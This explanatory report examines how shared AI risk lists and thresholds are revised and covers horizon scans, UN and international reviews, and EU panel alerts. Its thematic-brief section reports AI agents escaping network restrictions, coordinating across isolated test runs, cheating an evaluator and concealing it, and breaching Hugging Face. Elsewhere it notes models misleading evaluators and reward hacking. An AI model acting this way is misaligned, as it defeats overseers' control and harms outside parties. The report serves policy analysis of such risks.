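# Procedures for revising shared AI risk categories and thresholds when new risks emerge

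## What the shared risk lists contain and what it takes to change one

Shared AI risk frameworks are lists of severe harms, with thresholds attached, that several regulators, standards bodies or AI developers use in much the same form. Developers use them to decide which dangers to test a new model for. A risk category is a named harm that a framework requires people to assess, such as cyber offence or loss of control. A threshold is a number or capability level at which extra duties begin.

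The oldest of these texts dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. When a danger emerges that isn't on the lists, someone has to notice it, judge how serious it is, change the text and give developers time to adapt. A company can do this by publishing a new version of its own policy, while a legislature has to pass a law.

### The risks and thresholds that recur

Four categories appear in most of the main frameworks. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category covers models that help someone make or use these kinds of weapons. Cyber offence covers large-scale attacks on computer systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs and actions of large numbers of people or a few powerful ones.

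All four appear in European Union rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other firms' products. The heaviest duties concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists the four as risks that every signatory must assess. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a shorter list, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. OpenAI (2026) covers the same four as the EU in its Frontier Governance Framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers them in slightly different words. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific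 assessment that imposes no duties, also includes them, according to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

| Framework | CBRN harm | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | 10^26 FLOP |
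| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capability levels |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "misalignment" | Yes | Capability levels |
| International AI Safety Report | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The lists use the same labels but cover different risks. The EU code's cyber offence category includes models that make a human attacker much more effective. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so that part of the list excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step. California also sets a minimum level of harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

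Company lists have varied more than the table suggests. In December 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eleven policies covered biological or chemical weapons, ten covered cyber operations, and six covered automated AI research, which the EU code treats as one possible source of loss of control. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA named manipulation.

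The numerical thresholds are set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before they know what the model will be able to do, which is the main reason to use it as a trigger. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

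The lists are similar partly because they have a common origin. Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces its influence on eleven other companies' frameworks and then on the California, New York and EU rules. Agreement among experts is another plausible cause, since the International AI Safety Report includes the same four harms. But that report also covers labour market effects and threats to human autonomy, which none of the four rule-setting texts in the table lists as a separate category.

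### Three kinds of change

A revision can adjust a numerical threshold, add or remove a category, or change what an existing category covers. These changes differ in how much work they create and who has the power to make them.

Changing a compute threshold takes the least drafting because it requires no new theory of harm and no new tests, and developers can see at once whether they fall above or below it. The legal effect is still large, because the threshold determines who has duties at all. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the AI Act's figure as an "initial threshold" and calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, only the Legislature can change the figure, although a state department must advise it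 every year on whether to do so.

Lawmakers can also change what a threshold measures. New York first identified large developers by their spending on compute. A March 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The change narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties but did not alter the list of harms.

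Adding a category is harder because developers can't use it without an account of how the harm would come about, tests that detect the relevant capability, levels that separate tolerable from intolerable results, and safeguards for each level. Under the EU code, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Moving a risk to the specified list removes that option, which makes it awkward to move a risk that nobody can yet measure.

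The legal procedure for adding a category depends on which document contains the list. The AI Act's list of banned practices, which is separate from the systemic risks, had eight entries when the bans took effect in February 2025. Adding a ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, required amending legislation, and the ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A developer can change its own framework alone, as Google did in September 2025 when it issued a new version that added harmful manipulation, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Such a change binds only that company, but SB 53 gives it some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with their published frameworks and to publish any material change, with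 reasons, within 30 days.

Removing a category requires a different kind of evidence, showing that the harm is unlikely or mild. Developers produce that evidence by testing, and they have less reason to keep testing once the category is gone, so a mistaken removal is hard to discover.

Changing what an existing category covers is often the quickest option, since it can leave the list itself unchanged. The Commission has published guidelines that explain the AI Act's prohibitions with practical examples. Such guidelines influence companies and enforcers, but they cannot create a prohibition, and the courts ultimately decide what the law means. The EU code allows the same approach. Signatories agree to read it in light of its purpose, and its description of loss of control already mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to modification, so new evidence about any of these does not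 require a new category.

Interpretation cannot change what a category covers when its wording is precise. One California clause applies only to conduct without meaningful human oversight, so no guideline could extend it to a closely supervised cyberattack. Changing that coverage would require a new statute, as adding a category would.

### From first evidence to a rule that applies

Any revision, whichever kind it is, passes through four stages:

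- Detection: someone with a responsibility for the list, or with a route to those who have it, notices evidence of a risk.
- Assessment: experts judge how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether an existing category already covers it.
- Decision: the body with authority over the text proposes a change and adopts or rejects it.
- Transition: developers and regulators prepare, until the changed rule applies.

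Revision lag is the time this takes from end to end, that is, the date on which the changed rule applies minus the date of the first public evidence:

revision lag = application date − evidence date = detection + assessment + decision + transition

Four dates are enough to measure how long a given revision takes: first public evidence of the risk, formal proposal, adoption and application. The time from evidence to proposal combines detection and assessment, because outsiders can rarely tell when an official or a company first took a risk seriously. The time from proposal to adoption is the decision stage, and the time from adoption to application is the transition.

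Recent state laws show how long legislative changes can take. California's SB 53 took 265 days from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to its enactment on 29 September. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026 and that it applies from 1 January 2027, 280 days later. Detecting and assessing a new risk takes additional time.

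Company texts change faster. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. But version counts are weak evidence of responsiveness. Many revisions adjust governance or wording, and Google DeepMind took sixteen months to add manipulation to its framework.

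The evidence date is the least certain of the four. A theoretical paper, a laboratory demonstration and a real incident could each count as the first evidence of a risk, and they may be years apart. Companies may know of a problem long before the public does, in which case the lag measured from public evidence understates the true delay. The lag can be negative when a rule is written as a precaution, before any evidence appears. The full lag can be measured only for completed revisions. A risk that surfaced three years ago and is still on no list has a lag of at least three years, and an average that omits such cases will make the procedures look faster than they are.

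### Two ways to be wrong, and the value of standing still

A shared risk list can omit a serious risk or include a minor one. Including a minor risk wastes money and expert time and takes attention from graver dangers, but the mistake tends to come to light because the companies paying for the needless tests have good reason to complain. Omitting a serious risk is harder to notice. Few developers run a test that no rule requires, so the results that would expose the gap rarely appear.

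Rules for adding risks to a list must balance the error of admitting minor risks against that of excluding serious ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy on which its newer governance document builds, admits a capability only if the danger meets five criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring all five keeps minor risks out effectively but also excludes some serious ones. If a serious risk had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 59% of the time. A newly noticed risk is most likely to fail on measurability, because the tests usually come later. The EU code leans toward inclusion and invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is still incomplete.

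Bodies that share a risk list are more likely to all miss the same risk. If five bodies each draw up a list independently, and each has a one in five chance of missing a given risk, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000. If four of them copy the fifth, all five will miss it one time in five. Real frameworks lie between these extremes, but given the lineage that GovAI describes, they are far from independent. Frameworks also continue to move towards a common list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A year later, the company's governance document, which it wrote to match legal requirements, followed the EU's four areas.

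Some frameworks partly address risks missing from their lists. The EU code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, across public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. How many more risks this identifies depends on how thoroughly each developer looks. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, excludes any harm, however large, that fits none of its listed forms of conduct.

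Constant revision is still undesirable, because training a leading model is a large investment and its developer needs to know beforehand which rules will apply. Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of who is covered, it must consider whether developers could determine their status before training starts, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Vague duties create similar uncertainty. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then moved its text closer to California's.

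Regulators also benefit from stable categories. They can compare test results from one year to the next only if the categories stay the same, and they need time to hire people who understand each one. The EU code suggests three years' work in a directly relevant field as one qualification for those who run the tests, or equivalent experience where the field is new. A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York can reuse much of one assessment for all three while the lists resemble each other, and a change by one jurisdiction alone would reduce that benefit.

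But a threshold's effect can change even when the text does not. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its systemic-risk duties. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the chapter, they warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years as training runs grow. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, among other remedies. For the code itself, they proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, so that developers could plan around them, with emergency updates that take effect immediately only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

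## Horizon scanning and emerging-risk reviews

A scheduled review of a risk list can deal only with risks that someone has already noticed. Horizon scans and emerging-risk reviews are meant to find the rest. A horizon scan is an organised search for early signs of risks that are not yet on the agenda. An emerging-risk review starts a little later, when experts assess what researchers know about a newly noticed risk. In AI, the same body often does both and publishes the results together.

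### How a scan works, step by step

Conservation scientists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009, so it is one of the few with a record long enough to check. William Sutherland, who led the first scan, still helps run it. The latest edition lists 15 issues, including new AI tools and changes in forest finance, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

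In a scan of this kind, panel members first gather signals by questioning colleagues and reading outside their own specialisms, then each put forward a few candidate issues. A risk is considered only if a member, or someone the member talks to, has seen evidence of it. In conservation, most of that evidence is public, in field surveys and journals, but much of the early evidence about AI comes from tests inside the companies that build the models, where a panel of outsiders can't see it.

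The organisers then sift the candidates, merging duplicates and dropping topics that most people in the field already know. They look for issues that are novel and have a realistic chance of large effects, according to the Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). They prefer specific issues, such as one invasive fish species spreading through the Atlantic, because vague ones are hard to respond to. This preference can lead them to miss risks, since early evidence of a new danger is often vague. An issue also stops being novel once a scan has published it, so the next year's panel has a reason to pass over it even if nobody has acted.

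Experts then score the issues, usually with the Delphi method, in which they score each issue in private, discuss the shortlist and score again. Private scoring keeps senior members from swaying the rest, but the way organisers combine the scores can hide a warning from a minority. Suppose 24 experts rate an issue out of 100, and the eight who know the subject best give it 90 while the other sixteen give it 10. The median is 10, so the issue drops out, although the mean of 37 might have kept it in. Organisers can reduce this problem by also looking at the spread of scores.

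During follow-up, one or two people investigate each surviving issue and write it up. The whole conservation exercise has an annual budget of £9,000, according to the Applied Ecologists Blog, and the organisers often spend less. Following up an AI risk can cost far more, because somebody may have to build a test for a capability that nobody has measured before.

The last step, handing the findings to a decision-maker, is the weakest. The people who find a risk rarely control any list of risks, and those who do rarely have to reply to them. According to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*, Sutherland's first scan aimed to stimulate discussion among conservation and policy people and listed its 15 issues in no order of importance. When an unranked list goes to a whole profession, each reader can assume that someone else will deal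 with it.

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the first scan and found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues, and more involved in them, since 2009. It is unclear how much the scan contributed to this, because several of the issues had also become prominent in the news.

A stronger hand-over would name one recipient, set a date for a reply and require the recipient to give reasons for any refusal. The EU's qualified alert, a formal warning from a scientific panel to the Commission's AI Office, at least names the recipient. The general AI reviews do none of these things.

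### The bodies that do this for AI

Four bodies do most of the international scanning and reviewing.

| Body | Mandate from | Rhythm | Output | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Yearly, with interim updates | Synthesis of research | Governments at the AI summits |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly, August 2025 | Yearly, with briefs as issues arise | Assessments and thematic briefs | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
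| OECD incident monitor | OECD | Continuous | Database of reported incidents | Governments and the public |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Periodic | Trends in its own test results | UK government, developers and the public |

None of them can oblige a regulator, a standards body or a developer to change anything.

The International AI Safety Report is the longer-running of the two scientific reviews. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a writing team of more than 30 people drafted the second edition. Specialists reviewed the early chapters, and a consolidated draft then went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. The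 report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with opposing policies support the same text, but also means that governments receive no requests they would have to refuse.

A yearly report soon proved too slow. In the foreword to an October 2025 update, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the project, wrote that AI could change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025). The gap between publications fell from about nine months to a few weeks, then rose to about ten weeks before the second full edition.

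The 2026 edition is also narrower, covering only what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, and is meant to complement broader work such as the UN panel's. The narrower scope leaves more room to analyse each risk, but it makes the report less of a horizon scan, because it assumes that the next danger will come from the frontier.

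The UN panel has the broader remit, which is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN secretariat supports the panel's work but doesn't direct it, and the findings don't need UN approval. Under its mandate, the panel can produce findings relevant to policy but can't prescribe policy.

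The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026, 309 days after the resolution. The panel planned to update the report through the year and add thematic briefs as developments arose. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented it to the press a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The Dialogue is the panel's formal audience, but it is a forum for discussion and has no list of risk categories to amend. Rules can change only after a national regulator, the European Commission or a company takes up a finding.

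Bengio leads both reviews, and the UN also nominates a member of the expert panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. This overlap keeps the two reviews consistent, but a blind spot in one is likely to recur in the other, as with frameworks copied from one another.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor collects cases from news coverage, so it can reveal a pattern that no expert predicted. Because it depends on journalists finding out about an incident, it is good at detecting scams and deepfakes but poor at detecting anything that happens inside a laboratory.

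The UK AI Security Institute can detect some of what news coverage misses because it tests advanced models itself, often before release. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, pools results from about two years of testing. Such trends show how quickly a known danger is growing, but they are less useful for unknown dangers because the institute can plot trends only for capabilities it has already decided to test. The institute, which is not a regulator, also supplies part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report.

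The EU recently added a horizon scan with closer ties to a rule-maker, the European Commission. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission, and the service that gathers evidence for the group published its first horizon scan on 13 October 2026. A month later, the group and the Commission's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement on AI, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Unlike the two international reviews, the statement makes recommendations. The advisers want continuous monitoring, incident reporting, learning from near misses, and regulation that evolves in step with the technology. Their advice is addressed to the Commission, which is free to ignore it.

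### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026. It was about a breach that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions in OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises. They communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

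That evidence had limits. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was to be brief and to answer a specific set of questions, without a full search for root causes. The UN panel could therefore synthesise others' findings, but the companies still held much of the underlying record.

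The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "loss of control" in its usual sense, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer or halt an AI system acting on its own. Researchers had long identified three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), all three were present in this incident, in a real system outside the laboratory.

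The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. The graver one was that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and the agents may then break safety rules they have recognised and hide the fact. According to the brief, this can start with reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended, or with reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that produces the score. Greater capability can make both worse, because more capable agents are better at finding loopholes and concealing what they have done.

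Two of the panel's other findings are relevant to shared risk lists. The first is that the governance problem is moving from models to agents. The compute thresholds in Europe and California apply to models, and training compute doesn't measure how many copies of a model are working together or what they can reach on a network. The second is that an AI failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that any one country or organisation sees too few incidents to recognise every new pattern. This is an argument for pooling incident reports, though the panel did not recommend it. It reviewed practices from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

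The panel declined to predict how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. This position is defensible for a scientific body with one well-studied incident and disputed theories about the rest. It is difficult for regulators to use, however, because most procedures for changing a list require an estimate of how probable a harm is, and the panel did not give one.

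The brief was quick by the standards of international bodies. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face's report. The panel saved time partly by releasing an "advance unedited version", with corrected versions to follow at the same address.

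The delay was between 113 and 143 days, measured from the agents' first actions in May. The public knew nothing for the first 46 to 76 of those days, so a faster panel could have shortened only part of the delay. The disclosure also had effects before any expert review appeared. 80,000 Hours lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures by two other AI developers among the responses to the incident.

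Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated a failure of secure design and company oversight as a mystery about machines. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of how OpenAI had set up the system, because it gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate routes to it and enforced few norms. They would rely on corporate liability, which does not depend on a contested theory of catastrophe. They also question why the panel chose this case, and call the panel opaque.

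The panel did discuss liability, noting that courts would struggle with causation, with what counts as reasonable care, and with losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger objection to the brief's language. They cite a passage in which the panel describes agents as willingly making a sacrifice for the group, and they warn against reading motives into model-generated text. The caution is fair, but the main findings don't depend on those passages, because the agents got past network restrictions and into another company's systems whatever their written reasoning meant.

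The dispute affects whether a risk list needs revising. If the incident was a loss of control, the existing category may need to cover groups of agents and activity during testing. If it was ordinary negligence, the list can stay as it is, and regulators should enforce companies' existing security duties. Both readings can be true, and the panel's remark about overlooked cybersecurity partly supports each.

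### How often scans and forecasts are right

The conservation scan offers the best measured evidence on the accuracy of horizon scanning. Sutherland and colleagues traced each of the 15 issues from 2009 through the scientific literature and the news media over the following decade. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

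The hit rate is 73% (11 out of 15) if moderate effects count as a success, and 33% if only widespread effects do. Either figure is good for issues chosen because few people had heard of them, but with only 15 issues, the statistical uncertainty around 73% runs from about 45% to 92%. Sutherland also led the scan and the review, and prominence in journals and newspapers is only a rough guide to real harm.

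The larger gap concerns the issues that were never on the list. Two different measures apply:

hit rate = listed issues that proved important ÷ all listed issues

coverage = listed issues that proved important ÷ all issues that proved important

The ten-year review gives the scan's hit rate but not its coverage, meaning the share of important issues it identified. Calculating coverage would require an independent list of everything that mattered in conservation over the decade. If ten other issues of similar weight emerged, coverage was 52% (11 of 21), and if forty did, it was 22% (11 of 51). Coverage matters more for a shared risk framework because missed risks are harder to discover than false alarms.

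AI reviews are too new for a ten-year check, but forecasts of AI progress can be checked over a shorter period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that most groups had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

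| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
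| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more bullish than most. The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

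Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. When progress on such a curve is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so models can score near zero on a test shortly before they master it. An expert panel can make the same mistake if it rates a risk as remote because models score near zero on the relevant test.

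Over shorter periods, forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Every framework compared in the previous section includes cyber offence, but listing it had not made its pace easier to predict.

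These results suggest that forecast error grows with the time horizon. A panel that meets every year can correct its forecasts before they are badly wrong, but a legislature that needs two or three years to turn evidence into a rule in force has to rely on longer-range forecasts.

An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. If that pattern persists, dangerous capabilities will tend to arrive sooner than regulators expect, while models that cross a given compute threshold will tend to arrive later. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. A scan that corrects for underestimates of capability progress should therefore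 not assume that harm will arrive equally early.

### An early warning and a late one

AI reviews gave their clearest advance warning about models gaming their own tests. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues highlighted a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators, though they noted that the evidence came mainly from laboratories. By February 2026, their second full edition described this behaviour as more common and added that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations. On 1 July, 15 days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the UN panel wrote that "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported.

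The warning therefore came about nine months before the public evidence of real damage, but it was only partly right about where the damage would occur. In February, Bengio and colleagues stressed that, as a consequence, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. The damage instead occurred during training and testing, and the company harmed had no part in the exercise.

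The warning also shows that a hand-over can achieve little even when the message arrives. The February report lists OpenAI and Hugging Face among the companies that reviewed it, but reviewing a draft did not oblige either company to act on it. Three months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents began to get around their restrictions.

Emotional dependence on AI companions (chatbots designed to engage users' feelings) got attention much later. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the maker of one such app over her son's suicide. The highlights of the October 2025 update did not mention companions. The February 2026 edition covered them under risks to human autonomy, 16 months after the lawsuit. By then, some of the apps had tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment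 to it.

None of the rule-setting texts compared in the previous section has a separate category for this harm. Counting from the lawsuit, the revision lag had reached 26 months by December 2026 and was still growing. Leaving the harm off the shared lists may prove correct. The lists are meant for severe, large-scale harms, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on psychological effects as early and mixed, with some studies linking frequent use to loneliness. But the lists do not require the companies that follow them to test for dependence, so better evidence will have to come from elsewhere.

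## Alerts from the EU scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel has a stronger link to a regulator than the international reviews, which their readers are free to ignore. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They can also send the office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

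Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the panel and Article 90 gives it the power to issue alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's membership, voting rules and deadlines.

### Who sits on the panel

The panel's members serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association. According to the European Commission, most current members work in academia and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the two international scientific reviews, so the overlap between those reviews extends to this panel.

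Panel members can't be employees or contractors of an AI provider if the tie could affect their independence. This rule protects the panel from commercial pressure but excludes the people most likely to see the first evidence of a new danger.

The panel is less independent of the AI Office than it is of industry. The office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair, but on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

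Members have more freedom with alerts, because they may start preparing one at any time on their own initiative. But the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they start themselves.

### From suspicion to a vote

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

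The concrete-risk ground for an alert does not refer to the EU code's four specified risks, so a harm missing from every shared list could justify an alert if the panel can tie it to a particular model and show that it matters at EU level. The risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", which excludes general worries about where the technology is heading. Emotional dependence on AI companions might qualify if the panel had evidence about one widely used model, but a concern about companion apps as a group would not be enough.

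The classification ground covers models that should carry the heavier duties but don't. A developer may have failed to notify the Commission that its model passed 10^25 FLOP, or a model trained with less compute may be as capable as those above that threshold. Under the Act's underlying test, the heavier duties apply if a model has high-impact capabilities, judged with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

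An alert must contain a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts, and the panel's reasons. The panel adds any other information it thinks relevant, including material it has gathered itself. It doesn't have to estimate how probable the harm is, which makes an alert easier to write than most proposals to change a risk list. The UN panel, for example, considered loss of control a serious danger but couldn't put a number on it. An expert body in that position could still meet the standard of "reason to suspect".

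The vote is a harder requirement to meet because an alert needs a simple majority of all members (31 of the 60), so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The Commission chose this rule because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. The panel may adopt a silence procedure, which would speed up voting by letting a proposal pass unless members object.

Majority voting works badly when only a few members understand a risk. Suppose a danger is real and each of the 60 members, independently, has a 40% chance of finding the evidence convincing. The chance that a majority of at least 31 do so is less than 5%. Members talk to each other, so specialists can persuade the rest, but they need time. If 12 specialists all support an alert, they still have to persuade 19 of the other 48 members.

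### What the AI Office does with an alert

After a successful vote, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw them.
2. The AI Office checks whether the alert is complete and may ask for more information. The two-week period starts only once it has everything it asked for.
3. Within those two weeks, the office decides whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
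4. If it decides to go ahead, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.
5. The secretariat, after consulting the panel's chair, appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise on the measures.

The deadline applies to deciding whether to start an investigation, and there is no deadline for finishing one. Requests for more information can also delay the decision, because each one stops the alert from counting as complete.

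The AI Office has discretion over what happens after an alert. Recital 163 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that alerts would "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The implementing regulation doesn't require the office to give reasons for closing an alert, though it does require them for the much smaller decision to refuse the panel's request for company documents.

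If the office acts, the mildest step it can take is to demand documents and information from the developer. It can also evaluate the model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Panel members can serve as those experts. The Commission must release them from any other panel work that the evaluation might compromise.

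Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An alert can't replace that evaluation, however strong the panel's evidence is. The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any measure.

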